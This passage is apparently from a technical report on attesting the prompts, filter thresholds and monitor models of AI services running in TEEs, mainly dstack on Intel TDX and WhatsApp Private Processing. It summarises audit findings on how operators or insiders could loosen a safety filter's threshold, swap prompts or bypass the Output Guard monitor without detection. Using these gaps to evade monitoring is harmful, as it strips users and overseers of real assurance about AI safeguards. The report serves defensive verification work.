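### Remedies and their costs

The easiest improvement is to read each file only once. The program copies the prompt and the threshold into memory, then hashes and uses that copy. If it hashed the file and then opened it again to load the values, someone could swap the file in between. Hashing even a 20,000-word prompt takes less than a millisecond, so most of the effort is in programming and in auditing the source code.

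This does not address later changes. The operator can prevent them by giving the program no way to reload its settings and, ideally, sealing the memory as well. For files, IMA's appraisal feature can refuse to open a file with an invalid signature and, with the right rule, block writes to signed files. These protections also stop the operator from tightening the filter on running servers if attackers find a way past it.

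The servers would have to restart, which has one advantage. Servers in *OpenPcc* generate a new key at every start, so a client can no longer use an old token to send a message the server can read, and has to fetch a new one. But reloading a large model's weights can take minutes, and restarting interrupts conversations. Putting the filter in its own small TEE would avoid most of this delay and interruption, as long as the main server checks the filter's new report before sending the filter anything.

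Operators that change their settings often would do better to record each change in order. Before switching to 0.95, the program adds the new value's hash to the log and the register. If it crashes before the switch, the log lists a value that never took effect, which is much less harmful than an unlisted value in force. The program also has to record repeated values, which IMA skips by default. A threshold that changes weekly adds only 52 entries a year, so storage is not a problem. The verifier does the work of replaying the log and deciding whether each new value is acceptable. Clients with cached reports would still learn of a change late, unless the server also replaced its key each time.

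The remaining option is to measure the settings again each time they are used, as BIND would do for code. The filter program hashes the prompt and threshold whenever a message arrives, and signs the hash along with the result. Measuring on a timer is not enough, because a setting can change and change back between two measurements. For a prompt and a number, this takes very little computation if the program signs with a key that it has already attested. However, an attacker who had taken over the program could make it sign anything. The monitor M has many gigabytes of weights, too many to hash for every message, so the program would have to hash them once as they load and keep that memory read-only afterwards.

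## Intel TDX and dstack: hashing a deployment file into a register

Intel's TDX gives each protected virtual machine its own registers, and software inside the machine can add hashes to most of them while the machine runs. dstack, an open-source system for running containers in these machines, uses one register to record a hash of the deployment file, in which an operator describes its service. If the operator writes its filter threshold into this file, the attestation covers the threshold without the operator having to write any attestation code. dstack's project page lists the AI services OpenRouter and NEAR AI as production users.

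### Five registers

*Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) describes five registers of 48 bytes each. The first, MRTD, holds the launch measurement. While the host builds the virtual machine, an Intel-signed program called the TDX module hashes the address of each memory page and then its contents, in blocks of 256 bytes. The host then closes the measurement, and nobody can add to MRTD afterwards. The pages contain the virtual firmware, so MRTD identifies the firmware but not anything it loads later.

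The other four, RTMR0 to RTMR3, start at zero, and software in the virtual machine adds to them. They correspond roughly to the numbered registers of a TPM:

| TDX register | TPM registers | Intended use | Use in dstack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRTD | 0 | Virtual firmware | Virtual firmware |
| RTMR0 | 1, 7 | Firmware data and configuration | Virtual hardware, including processor count and memory size |
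| RTMR1 | 2–5 | Kernel, initial file system, boot parameters | Linux kernel |
| RTMR2 | 8–15 | Applications of the operating system | Kernel command line, initial file system |
| RTMR3 | None | Reserved | The operator's application |

The first three columns follow Cheng and colleagues, and the last follows dstack's attestation guide. Linux file measurement normally puts its hashes in register 10, which falls in the range of RTMR2.

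Anyone can compute the expected values of the first four registers from a published dstack image and the size of the machine, using a tool that runs on an ordinary computer. The kernel command line contains a hash of the main file system, so these four values identify the whole operating system. dstack also has a development image that allows remote login, so a verifier has to check that the reference values come from the production image.

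An attestation report, which Intel calls a quote, contains all five registers and 64 bytes of report data. The processor first produces a version that only software on the same machine can check. A separate Intel program on that machine, the quoting enclave, checks this version and signs it so that outsiders can verify it.

### The extend operation

Software adds to a register by handing over a digest, which is usually the hash of some item. The TDX module then computes

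`new = SHA384( old ‖ digest )`

Suppose the software adds digest *a* and then digest *b* to an empty register. The result is

`SHA384( SHA384( 0 ‖ a ) ‖ b )`

Adding *b* first would give `SHA384( SHA384( 0 ‖ b ) ‖ a )`. The inputs to the outer hash differ, so the two orders produce unrelated final values.

To remove *b*, an attacker would need another digest *x* that returns the register to its earlier value, so that `SHA384( new ‖ x ) = old`. This requires finding an input that produces a chosen output, and nobody knows a practical way to do that with SHA-384. Restarting the virtual machine empties the register, but it also empties the others, and the whole boot has to run again.

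If a program records a threshold of 0.80, then 0.95, then 0.80 again, the register ends up with a different value from the one it had after the first entry. Its 48 bytes identify the full sequence, but nobody can read the sequence from them, so the machine also has to supply an event log. The log needs no protection of its own, because a verifier that replays an altered log gets a value that doesn't match the register.

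### What dstack records at boot

The operator describes its service in a file, `app-compose.json`. Most of the file is a string containing a Docker Compose file, which lists the containers to run and their images, start commands and settings. Other fields hold a script to run before the containers start and a list of permitted environment variables.

The host passes this file to the virtual machine through a shared folder. During boot, dstack computes the file's SHA-256 hash, called the compose-hash, and adds it to RTMR3. It does this before it requests the keys for the disk and for secure connections. Phala's *How to Verify Your Application with MR-CONFIG-ID* (2026), an article by the company that develops dstack, lists ten events in RTMR3:

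| | Event | Recorded value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `system-preparing` | Empty marker |
| 2 | `app-id` | Identifier of the application |
| 3 | `compose-hash` | Hash of the deployment file |
| 4 | `instance-id` | Identifier of this virtual machine |
| 5 | `boot-mr-done` | Empty marker |
| 6 | `mr-kms` | Measurement of the key server |
| 7 | `os-image-hash` | Hash of the operating system image |
| 8 | `key-provider` | Type and identity of the key server |
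| 9 | `storage-fs` | File system used for storage |
| 10 | `system-ready` | Empty marker |

dstack turns each event into a digest with a fixed prefix:

`digest = SHA384( 0x08000001 ‖ ":" ‖ name ‖ ":" ‖ value )`

The sixth event makes it impossible to compute RTMR3 in advance. At start-up the virtual machine tries several key servers and records the measurement of whichever one it connects to, so two boots with the same deployment file can produce different values. A verifier has to replay the log instead:

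1. It checks the signature on the attestation report and compares MRTD and RTMR0 to RTMR2 with their reference values.
2. It recomputes each event's digest from the name and value in the log.
3. Starting from 48 zero bytes, it extends a register of its own with the digests in order.
4. It compares the result with the RTMR3 value in the report.
5. It takes the compose-hash from the log and compares it with the hash of the deployment file that it expects.

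Step 2 is easy to leave out. The replay instructions in Phala's documentation start from the digests already listed in the log. Replaying these confirms that the digests are genuine, but it doesn't detect a false value placed next to a genuine digest. Phala's *dstack Security Update* (2026) concedes that users could misunderstand the "event log verified" result from the company's verifier. That result covered the replay of the digests but not the meaning of the events.

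In the same update, the company disclosed a much worse flaw, which it rated critical. Its verification library did not check the identity of the quoting enclave, so it could have accepted a report signed by an unauthorised enclave, with any values in the registers. An outside researcher found both flaws. The company fixed the library, clarified the documentation and found no evidence that anyone had exploited either flaw.

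Phala warns in its checklist that a verifier can't trust the values in the log without replaying it, so a client that wants to know a filter's threshold should always replay the log unless it uses the shortcut below. In its guide, however, Phala treats replay as an advanced check and calls the basic checks suitable for most uses.

### The launch-time alternative

TDX reports also have a 48-byte field called MRCONFIGID, which plays much the same role as the host data field on AMD hardware. The host sets it before the virtual machine boots, and software inside cannot change it. In the simpler of dstack's two formats, the field contains

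`0x01 ‖ compose-hash ‖ 15 zero bytes`

Services that use a key server have a second format, which also covers the application's identifier and the key server's type and identity:

`0x02 ‖ Keccak256( compose-hash ‖ app-id ‖ type ‖ identity ) ‖ 15 zero bytes`

The client can calculate the expected value in advance and compare it with the report, without replaying an event log. The same configuration always gives the same value, because the field leaves out the measurement that varies between boots. Anyone who writes such a client should test it, because Phala's article specifies Keccak-256 but its sample code calls SHA3-256, a related function that gives different results. A client that used the wrong one would reject genuine servers.

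The host chooses the value of MRCONFIGID, and the host is the party that attestation is meant to guard against, so dstack's start-up code checks the value. According to zkSecurity, a firm that audited dstack in 2025, this code hashes the deployment file it has received and stops the boot if the hash does not match the field. A client that relies on MRCONFIGID still has to check the registers that identify the operating system, because a different system might skip the comparison.

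dstack itself skips it when the field is all zeros. Images older than version 0.5.2 always leave it that way, and so does the sample report in Phala's field reference. Clients then have to go back to the event log.

MRCONFIGID is fixed at launch. If a program records a new threshold in RTMR3 an hour later, MRCONFIGID stays the same, and a client that checks only that field won't detect the change. It works best for services that restart whenever a setting changes.

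### The example service

The example service could put its settings in the Docker Compose part of the deployment file. For simplicity, suppose that one program in one virtual machine assembles the prompt, runs the classifier C and passes conversations to the monitor M. The hashes here are invented and shortened:

```yaml
services:
  server:
    image: example/server@sha256:51c0…
    environment:
      PROMPT_SHA256: "a41f…"
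      BLOCK_AT: "0.80"
      CLASSIFIER_SHA256: "77de…"
      MONITOR_SHA256: "09b3…"
```

When the program starts, it fetches the prompt P and the weights of C and M, hashes them, and exits if any hash differs from the one in the file. The threshold needs no such step because the file contains the number itself.

Now the operator changes `"0.80"` to `"0.95"` and restarts the virtual machine, since dstack reads and measures the file during boot. If the machine keeps its image, size and disk, a verifier sees the following:

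| Value | After the change |
|---|---|
| MRTD, RTMR0, RTMR1, RTMR2 | Same |
| `app-id` and `instance-id` in the log | Same |
| `compose-hash` in the log | Different |
| RTMR3 | Different |
| MRCONFIGID, if the service uses it | Different |

dstack derives the application's identifier from the first version of the file and keeps it through updates. In the replay, the first two events produce the same intermediate values as before. The third event contains the new compose-hash, so every value from that point on differs, even where the later events are identical.

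A verifier can learn very little from a new RTMR3 value, since a different key server would also have changed it. The useful evidence is the compose-hash in the log, but a new hash shows only that something in the file has changed, which could be a comment. To find out what changed, the verifier needs both versions of the file, so the operator has to publish its deployment files or at least show them to an auditor.

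An operator can keep the filter's threshold secret by adding a long random value to the file and publishing only the file's hash. Outsiders then can't find the threshold by trying values until the hash matches, as they can with Linux file measurement. Users can tell whether two servers run the same file, but not how strict the filter is.

Replacing the hash of P, C or M in the file has the same effect on the registers as changing the threshold. If the operator instead edits P in its database and leaves the file alone, all five registers can stay the same. Protection then depends on the program, which checks the prompt against its hash at the next start and exits because they don't match. The operator could avoid relying on this check by writing the full text of P into the file, but then everyone who verifies the file could read the prompt.

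### What the compose-hash leaves out

Where the operator stores the threshold decides whether the compose-hash covers it:

| Location of the threshold | Does changing it alter the compose-hash? |
|---|---|
| Written in the deployment file | Yes |
| Inside an image identified by its hash | Yes, because the new image has a new hash |
| Inside an image identified by a tag | No |
| A permitted environment variable | No |
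| The `.user-config` file | No |
| A database or control service | No |

zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack*, which two consultants carried out between 26 May and 13 June 2025, describes several of these gaps. It reports 14 findings, one rated high and seven medium. Four of the 14 directly affect how far a user can rely on the recorded configuration.

One concerns environment variables. Operators need to give a service its passwords and access keys without showing them to the host, so dstack accepts encrypted values for any variable whose name is on a permitted list. The deployment file contains the list but not the values. If the file above had `BLOCK_AT: "${BLOCK_AT}"` and the list included `BLOCK_AT`, the compose-hash would be the same whether the value was 0.80 or 0.95. Phala's documentation explains how to replace these values on an existing deployment with one command.

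The host could replace these values too. dstack encrypts them with the application's public key, but zkSecurity pointed out that the host's software can get this key from the key server and encrypt its own values. The encryption keeps the values secret but does not show who chose them. zkSecurity recommended signing the values or having the application check them. The developers expanded the documentation and planned a "launch token". Phala's current documentation mentions one whose hash goes in the deployment file. Such a token might keep the host from substituting values, but the operator would have the token and could still change the threshold.

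Phala's full verification checklist has no item for these values. Phala nevertheless offers a proof that no compromise is possible once every item passes, arguing that everything in the virtual machine is measured or verified. An operator could raise the threshold through an environment variable and still pass every item. Clients can protect themselves by reading the list of permitted variable names and refusing to connect if it includes a setting they care about.

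Image names cause a similar problem. A tag such as `latest` is a label that the image's owner can move to a new version at any time, while a digest is a hash of the image's contents. The compose-hash covers whichever of the two the operator wrote in the file. zkSecurity found that if the file uses a tag, someone with access to the image registry could swap the program and the next boot would still produce a valid attestation. The auditors wanted dstack to reject images without a digest. The developers agreed to say in the documentation that digests are mandatory for production.

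*Dstack* (2025), a paper by the system's developers, describes dstack as measuring the application images themselves. Hashing the deployment file is equivalent if the file identifies images by digest, but not if it uses tags. The sample AI deployment on dstack's project page uses the tag `latest` for the inference server vLLM and gives the model's name without a hash or version. Both the program and the weights could therefore change without altering the compose-hash.

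The auditors also found that RTMR3 did not cover two files in the shared folder. One holds system settings such as the addresses of key servers, most of which the host fills in. The other, `.user-config`, is meant for the application's own settings, so it's an obvious place to keep a threshold. zkSecurity rated this finding low and recommended measuring both files. The developers instead documented why they thought this unnecessary. They may be right for many applications, but a service that kept its filter settings in `.user-config` would have no attestation of them.

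The fourth finding was that the key server, in the test set-up from the project's instructions, gave an application its original keys without checking the compose-hash. zkSecurity worried mainly that a malicious start-up script could steal secrets. A client that verified the service once and afterwards recognised it by its signing key would also be at risk, because a new deployment file with a threshold of 0.95 could run with the old key. In production, a public contract on a blockchain can list the hashes that may run. This stops outsiders from deploying their own file, but whoever controls the contract can approve another hash.

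The developers changed the code for several other findings, including the high-rated one about firmware that trusted the host, but they dealt with all four of these mainly through documentation. Operators therefore have to be careful when writing their deployment files, as do verifiers when reading them.

In two further findings, the auditors reported that the production image still contained programs for console logins and for remote control by the host. A host that managed to start either one could have taken over the machine after boot and overwritten the threshold in memory without changing any register. The auditors found no direct way to do this, and the developers removed the remote-control program and hardened the image.

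### Recording changes while the service runs

dstack does nothing automatically about data that a program fetches after boot. Since version 0.5.0 of its operating system, however, a program can add its own events to RTMR3 through a function that Phala's documentation calls `emitEvent`. Before switching to a new threshold, the example server could record an event named `filter-threshold` with the value 0.95. This would be the eleventh entry in the log, and any later attestation report would cover it.

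Clients might still miss a newly recorded threshold if they check only the server's certificate. dstack can put an attestation report and the event log inside the certificate that a server presents when a client connects. According to zkSecurity's description, dstack collects both when it creates the certificate, so the certificate, like a cached report, omits any threshold recorded since. The server would have to replace its certificate after every change, or clients would have to request a new report.

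The digest formula also doesn't include the sender's identity. Programs reach `emitEvent` through a local socket, which the operator can make available to any container. A logging container with access to the socket could record a threshold of 0.80 while the filter uses 0.95. A verifier can see in the deployment file which containers have access, and should read the source code of each one.

In *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose not to use RTMR3 for things that change often. Their system runs many pods, which are small groups of containers, in one TDX virtual machine. Adding every pod to the register would change its value constantly. The log would also grow without limit, and a verifier would need the complete history to check a single pod.

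Instead, a program called the agent hashes a pod's full specification, including its images, commands and environment variables. When the pod requests an attestation report, the agent combines this hash with the pod's identity and puts the result in the report data. RTMR3 contains the agent's own configuration and public key, and the agent stops adding to it once the machine is set up. In a test, starting 20 more pods left RTMR3 unchanged because the agent added nothing to it. The paper attributes this to the register being append-only, but an append-only register accepts new entries at any time.

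The agent also uses the operating system's kernel to identify which process has contacted it. When one pod claimed to be another, the report contained the caller's real identity. Producing a report took about 24 milliseconds, so a server could easily obtain a new one for each connection.

For the example service, the same method would put a hash of the current settings in the report data. Clients could then check the current threshold without replaying the log, but not earlier ones. If the operator raised the threshold to 0.95 for an hour and then restored the old value, the reports before and after would contain the same settings hash, whereas RTMR3 would reflect both changes. A user about to send a message mostly needs the current value, but an auditor investigating last week's answers needs the history and has to save the log before each restart, because restarting resets the register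 to zero.

### Why the recording program matters

TDX accepts any 48 bytes that software in the virtual machine supplies as a digest, without opening files or checking what the digest stands for. *Portrait of a TEE*, a post on the forum of the research group Flashbots, warns that the user data in an attestation report is easy to fake. An application's own register entries have the same weakness, because both show only that some program recorded a value.

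The deployment file has this limitation too. If the operator's program ignored `BLOCK_AT` and always blocked at 0.95, the replay would still succeed and the client would read 0.80 in a genuine deployment file.

To rule this out, the verifier has to connect the file to the program's behaviour. The first four registers identify the operating system that measured the file. The compose-hash identifies the file, and the file identifies the program's image by its digest. Someone then has to read the source code and confirm that the image was built from it, either by rebuilding the image or by checking a signed record of the build. The code should take its threshold from `BLOCK_AT`, check P, C and M against their hashes before using them, and have no other way to change any of them later. If the code makes exceptions for some customers, the verifier can't tell from the registers whether one applied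 to a particular message.

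## WhatsApp Private Processing: prompts and thresholds in the attestation

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that its owner, Meta, cannot read them. This makes it hard to offer AI features that need Meta's servers, so the company built Private Processing, which summarises messages and suggests wording inside TEEs. Private Processing also powers a private mode for talking to Meta's chatbot, according to Gulf News' *WhatsApp launches ‘Incognito Chat’ so Meta can’t read your AI conversations*. Meta hashes prompts and thresholds separately from the programs that use them, whereas dstack records one hash for a whole deployment file. Meta registers each hash with an outside company, and proof of the registration goes into the attestation that the user's phone checks.

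Six consultants from Trail of Bits examined the system in February 2025, before its launch, with access to the source code and to running machines. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. Meta resolved 16, partly resolved four and left eight open, all rated low-severity or informational.

### What the measurement missed

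Issue 13 is the most relevant to runtime configuration. At start-up, each machine read settings, certificates and other files from a disk image that its host supplied. The launch measurement did not cover this image. One file set environment variables for a program that ran with full privileges. On Linux, the variable `LD_PRELOAD` names extra code to load into a program as it starts, so an insider at Meta could have put malicious code on the disk image, pointed the variable at it and copied out users' messages. The measurement would still have matched its reference value, so phones would have kept connecting.

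Meta now accepts only a fixed list of variables, and each value can have at most 50 characters, limited to letters, digits, dots, underscores and dashes. These rules keep out code, but the measurement still doesn't include the values. `0.95` is an allowed value, so if Meta ever passed a filter threshold through this file, the host could change it without affecting the measurement.

Issue 17 concerned ACPI tables, which describe a machine's hardware to the operating system and can contain small programs for it to run. The host supplies these tables, and the launch measurement left them out. The auditors wrote a table for an imaginary device, and its code put a number of their choice at a memory address of their choice during start-up. An attacker who did the same could alter any program on the machine, including the comparison in a safety filter.

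Meta responded by replacing the bootloader. The launch measurement now includes a hash of the expected tables, and the bootloader's check fails if the host supplies tables that don't match it. If the host also changes the expected hash, the measurement changes, which a phone can detect.

The missing nonce was issue 7. The server's report data contained a hash of its public key but nothing chosen by the client. An attacker who had once extracted the private key from a genuine machine could therefore have reused the same report indefinitely, from an ordinary server with no TEE. The genuine machine didn't have to be Meta's, because phones didn't check whose AMD chip had signed the report. Meta now includes in the report the random value that a client sends at the start of every connection under TLS, the standard encryption protocol. It also publishes a list of its own chips' certificates, although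 outsiders cannot confirm that those chips are in Meta's buildings and intact.

Trail of Bits' April 2026 blog post, *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, recommends a stronger link for new designs, in which the attestation report would cover a value derived from the whole opening exchange between client and server.

The post also concludes from the first two issues that a TEE must either measure the data it loads or treat that data as potentially hostile. Treating data as hostile works for an environment variable, since Meta can describe a harmless one, but it is much less useful for a threshold. Both 0.80 and 0.95 are plausible settings, and a program cannot tell which one the operator announced. Measured code could reject anything above a limit, say 0.85, but a user who wants to know the exact setting needs a measurement of it. Even a limit is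 hard to write for system prompts, because no simple check separates a fair prompt from a manipulative one.

### A prompt's route into the attestation

Meta measures its prompts. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper that the company last updated in October 2026, explains how. A phone connects to a machine called the Orchestrator, which passes work to other machines that run the models. If the example service worked this way, its system prompt P would take the following route:

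1. The operator archives P and sends its hash to Cloudflare, the internet infrastructure company that keeps Meta's transparency log.
2. Cloudflare adds the hash to the log and returns a signature, with the time and a serial number called an epoch. This signed entry is the transparency proof.
3. Before an Orchestrator machine starts, its host puts P and the proof in a folder that the two share.
4. During start-up, a program called the package loader hashes P and checks the result against the proof.
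5. A phone connects and sends a nonce. A second program, the attestation agent, creates a new key pair and assembles a bundle containing the nonce, AMD's certificates for the chip and the transparency proofs, including the one for P.
6. The agent puts the hashes of the public key and the bundle in the report data field and requests an attestation report from the AMD security processor.
7. The agent returns a certificate that contains the key, the bundle and the report. The phone checks them all before it sends any messages.

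The AMD hardware does not measure P. As with other machines that use measured direct boot, the launch measurement goes no further than the initial file system. That contains a hash of the main file system, which in turn contains the package loader and the attestation agent. A verifier therefore relies on a chain:

`launch measurement → main file system → loader and agent → proof for P`

In outline, the report data for a connection is:

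`H( public key ), H( nonce ‖ AMD certificates ‖ transparency proofs )`

The field holds 64 bytes, so two 32-byte hashes would fill it exactly, though Meta doesn't give the layout. The key and the nonce change with every connection, so the field's value does too, and a verifier can't tell from it alone whether P has changed. The verifier has to recompute the second hash from the bundle and then look at the proof for P.

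This is how a phone would react to various changes:

| Change on the server | Launch measurement | Proofs in the bundle | Does the phone connect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New prompt, registered with Cloudflare | Same | New proof for the prompt | Yes |
| New prompt, not registered | Same | No valid proof for the prompt | No, and the machine should not even start |
| Threshold overwritten in memory after loading | Same | Same | Yes |
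| New attestation agent, registered | New | New proof for the system image | Yes |
| New attestation agent, not registered | New | No valid proof for the system image | No |

The first row shows a big difference from the systems in earlier sections. A dstack client can compare the compose-hash with the hash of a file it has read. WhatsApp has no such reference value for the prompt and accepts any prompt that Meta has registered, as long as the entry is of the right kind and still valid. Cloudflare signs the hashes that Meta submits without assessing the content that was hashed.

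Step 4 failed when the auditors tested it. They altered one of the registered items so it no longer matched its hash. The checking program printed an error and stopped, but the main service started anyway. Hess and colleagues, who were mainly concerned with the theft of messages, rated this issue low. It was serious for anyone who wants to know which prompt applied, because the service could have run with an altered prompt that had failed its check. Meta fixed the issue, and in a later test the main service did not start after a failed check.

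The chain also has a weak point in the attestation agent, because the hardware signs whatever hashes the agent supplies, as it does for programs that write to Intel's runtime registers. Meta runs its application in a container on the same virtual machine as the agent. The auditors warned that an application that broke out of its container could make the agent report false measurements. They recommended strictly isolating the two and checking every package before it loads, so that a package designed to break out would at least appear in the log.

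Outsiders also need to know what the agent's program does. Meta releases its system images to researchers as binaries, but it has not made them fully reproducible from public source code. Hess and colleagues pointed out that changing a single instruction in one program could create a back door.

### Thresholds and models in the log

Meta divides the log into namespaces, one for each kind of item. The white paper lists twelve, all beginning with `prod.pc.`, and warns that the list may change. These matter most for prompts, filters and monitors:

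| Namespace | Meta's description | Closest part of the example service |
|---|---|---|
| `orchestrator.prompt` | Prompts | P |
| `orchestrator.integrity_rules` | Thresholds for integrity checks | The value 0.80 |
| `orchestrator.soma_blobs` | Integrity database | None |
| `orchestrator.container` | Orchestrator container | The programs that assemble the prompt and apply the filter |
| `predictor.llm` | LLM model | The main model, and perhaps C and M |

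Separate namespaces make a change easier to interpret. If the operator raises the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95, a new entry appears under `integrity_rules`, while the entries under `prompt` and `container` need not change. In dstack, a new compose-hash does not distinguish a threshold change from a change to the prompt or container.

In the white paper, Meta does not say what the scores in the integrity checks measure, how many thresholds there are or what happens when a message exceeds one. At Meta, "integrity" usually refers to work against harmful content, so these thresholds probably decide when a filter acts.

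The 2025 design also included a monitor called the Output Guard, a second language model that checks whether message summaries comply with Meta's standards. *Security and Privacy Assessment*, a separate audit by NCC Group (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025), describes how it runs on its own machine, whose attestation the Orchestrator verifies before sending it anything. At the time, phones verified only the Orchestrator, so users depended on the Orchestrator's program to use a genuine Output Guard.

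That program required a valid transparency proof but did not check its namespace. An insider could have redirected a request meant for the Output Guard to a machine that wrote summaries, and the Orchestrator would have accepted that machine as genuine. The wrong model would then have done the monitoring, or none would. Worse, a phone would have accepted a malicious image with a proof from an unwatched test log. Meta's first fix limited clients to a set of trusted namespaces, which still allowed mix-ups between different types of trusted machine. The current white paper describes separate policies on which machines may connect to each other, which should prevent such mix-ups.

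Private Processing's privacy rules limit what a monitor can do. The system does not keep messages after a session, so a monitor like M could not return to a conversation hours later and could see only as much history as the phone sends with each request. Meta also says it designed the system so that the company cannot infer a classification model's decisions, even from the amount of traffic. M could therefore help block an answer, but it couldn't alert the operator's staff. An operator that wants both this degree of privacy and human review of suspected misuse would have to change the design.

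### Expiry, revocation and the phone's policy

A log entry shows that Meta released an item at some point. In the system that the auditors first saw, entries never expired, so an insider could have gone back to an old image with a known security hole. Bakos Lang and colleagues counted this among their three most notable findings, whereas Trail of Bits classed it as informational. The stricter view is more convincing for prompts and thresholds, because an operator could announce that it had tightened its filter, run last year's looser settings on some machines, and still produce a valid proof.

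Entries now expire after a period that depends on the namespace and on how often Meta expects to release something new. The white paper gives periods of weeks for system images and months for models. A host that could set the machine's clock back could make expired entries appear valid, so Meta takes the time from an authenticated source at start-up and then from a counter on the AMD chip that the host cannot influence.

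Meta can also withdraw an entry early. It keeps one revocation list for all namespaces, has Cloudflare sign it, and includes it in the bundle. It publishes a new list every three hours, and each signature is valid for 24 hours. If Meta finds at 10:00 that it has released a threshold of 0.95 by mistake and revokes it, the next list should be out by 13:00. But a host still running the old setting could withhold the new list and present one signed at 09:59, which phones would accept until 09:59 the next day.

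The rules for all this are in the WhatsApp app, which contains AMD's root key, Cloudflare's public key, the oldest acceptable version of AMD's firmware, and a policy that specifies which kinds of item must have a proof and how fresh each proof must be. With each request, the phone also sends the time, its minimum firmware versions and its trusted log keys. When the Orchestrator checks the other machines, it uses whichever time is later and whichever minimum versions are higher, the phone's or its own.

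The white paper doesn't give the full policy, so a reader cannot tell whether a phone would reject a bundle that had no proof for `integrity_rules`. Researchers might find out by reverse-engineering the app, but Bakos Lang and colleagues noted that the client's source code is not public and that checking its behaviour would take significant work. Meta also writes the app, so it could relax the policy in an update. WhatsApp users must rely on Meta's verifier, whereas dstack users can choose or write a different one.

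These rules don't limit an item to one valid version at a time. Meta releases a new system image about once a week, and according to Trail of Bits each one expires after three weeks, so about three versions are valid at any time. Neither document gives a time limit for prompts or thresholds. If the operator released new thresholds weekly and let them expire after two months, eight or nine sets would be valid at once. The operator could register a threshold of 0.80 on 1 June and one of 0.95 on 8 June, then run each on half of its machines, and every phone would accept both.

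Meta would at least find it hard to choose which users get which version. Phones reach the system through a relay run by another company, Fastly, which hides their internet addresses while a machine is being selected, and they log in with credentials that don't identify the user. An operator could still test a prompt on 5% of its machines, but couldn't easily target one journalist with it. However, Hess and colleagues described how an insider could narrow down the machines that serve one region, an issue Meta left open. Requests also include the phone's language and region settings, so the Orchestrator's program could choose a prompt by country after the connection is made. Researchers would have to look for such a rule in the released program.

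### What users learn about a prompt they cannot read

Meta sorts its registered items into auditable ones, which it releases to eligible researchers, and private ones, which it does not release. Programs, revocation lists and machine identities are auditable, while models and system prompts are private. A user can therefore learn that Meta registered a prompt with a certain hash at a certain time and that the server had a valid proof for it, but not what the prompt says.

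The white paper does not make clear who may inspect the thresholds. Its list of item types includes them in neither the private group, which officially contains only models and prompts, nor the auditable group. Their absence from the private group would leave them open to researchers, but Meta may want to keep them secret from attackers.

Even if users can't read the prompt behind a hash, two of them can compare hashes to see whether they got the same prompt. A user who notices that summaries have changed in tone can check whether the prompt changed in the same week. Users can't do either with a published prompt like Grok's, because they can't verify that the server is running it.

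The hash could also confirm that a leaked prompt file is genuine. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the leaked Claude prompts are genuine, but if someone leaked a prompt file from Private Processing, anyone could hash it and look for the result in the log. The copy would have to match Meta's file byte for byte. A prompt that a user extracted from the model would rarely match exactly, and the file would not include text that the program fills in for each request.

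An attacker can guess the contents of a short file from its hash, as with Linux file measurement, unless Meta adds a random value to the file. Three thresholds between 0 and 1, each set to two decimal places, have 101³, or about a million, possible combinations, and a computer can hash them all in about a second. Ten thresholds would have about 10²⁰ combinations, too many for ordinary attackers to try.

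Some outside reviewers have seen the prompts themselves. Trail of Bits says other firms can inspect private items under a confidentiality agreement, and NCC Group's review in the first half of 2025 covered the prompt templates for the summaries and the Output Guard. But Meta can register a new prompt at any time, and users can't tell whether a reviewer has read the one on their server. Reviewers could solve this by publishing the hashes of the prompts they have approved. This would also fix the prompt certificates that Lin and colleagues proposed, because a phone could compare the hash in a certificate with the one in the attestation.

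Any such comparison needs a hash that stands for exactly one configuration, and Trail of Bits found that Meta's did not. A registered item can be a folder with several files. Meta hashed the contents of each file and then hashed the results in alphabetical order of the file names:

`digest = SHA256( SHA256( file 1 ) ‖ SHA256( file 2 ) )`

The names determine the order but are not part of the input. Hess and colleagues showed how renaming files could make the server use the wrong prompt for long conversations. The same trick would work for thresholds if Meta hashes them in the same way:

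| | First file | Second file |
|---|---|---|
| As registered | `default` contains 0.80 | `test` contains 0.95 |
| As loaded | `archive` contains 0.80 | `default` contains 0.95 |

Both folders have the same digest, so every check passes, but the program now reads 0.95 as its default. An attacker can only rearrange contents that Meta has registered, which limits the damage. But if a folder holds prompts for different occasions, the attacker still has many ways to swap one for another.

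The auditors suggested packing each folder into a single archive file and hashing that, so that the hash would cover the file names. Meta left the issue open. It replied that private items cannot run unmeasured code and that its code reviews and access controls make the attack less feasible. The first point addresses the auditors' main worry, a malicious model file that takes over the machine, but not a swapped prompt or threshold, which can change what users get without any code. The October 2026 white paper does not say whether Meta has since changed the hashing method.

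### A log without a Merkle tree

When Meta announced Private Processing in April 2025, it promised that any attempt to weaken its privacy guarantee would either make the system fail or become publicly discoverable. Public discovery depends on the log, because a secret release is discoverable only if everyone sees the same list of releases.

Many transparency logs guarantee this with a Merkle tree. The log hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash is left. This root hash depends on every entry. Two people with the same root know they have the same log, and a short proof can show that today's log extends yesterday's without changing it. For a log of a million entries, about 20 hashes will prove that a particular entry is included.

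According to a footnote in the white paper, Cloudflare's log is a simple list in which Cloudflare signs each entry separately, not a log of this kind. The transparency proof that a phone checks is therefore Cloudflare's signed statement that it registered a hash, and the phone cannot independently verify that the hash is on the list that researchers see.

Suppose a researcher downloads epoch 500 on Monday and finds hash A. On Friday, Cloudflare gives hash B for epoch 500 to someone else. Both signatures are valid, and neither person will notice unless they compare that exact epoch. Trail of Bits recommended that each entry include the one before it:

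`D(x+1) = SHA256( D(x) ‖ T(x+1) )`

Here *D(x)* is the state of the log at epoch *x* and *T(x+1)* is the next item's hash. Two people who agree on the latest value of *D* also agree on the whole history. The auditors recommended a Merkle tree for the longer term.

Meta and Cloudflare would have to collude to exploit the gap. The auditors had agreed to leave this collusion out of their review and rated the issue informational. Meta replied that later versions would allow cryptographic verification without relying on any one outside company. More than a year later, the white paper still describes the simple list.

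Rewriting a log entry for an auditable program could do severe damage, because it might hide a malicious release. The log shows so little about private prompts that rewriting one of their entries would mostly affect dates and the number of versions. Researchers could still lose track of how often a prompt had changed, and reviewers might find that a hash they had approved was no longer listed.

### Evidence for a connection

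The nonce, the key and the proofs are all specific to one connection. By checking them, a phone can verify that it is connected to a machine whose attestation agent reported certain prompts, thresholds and programs. This supports the claim that the reported configuration was in force when the connection began.

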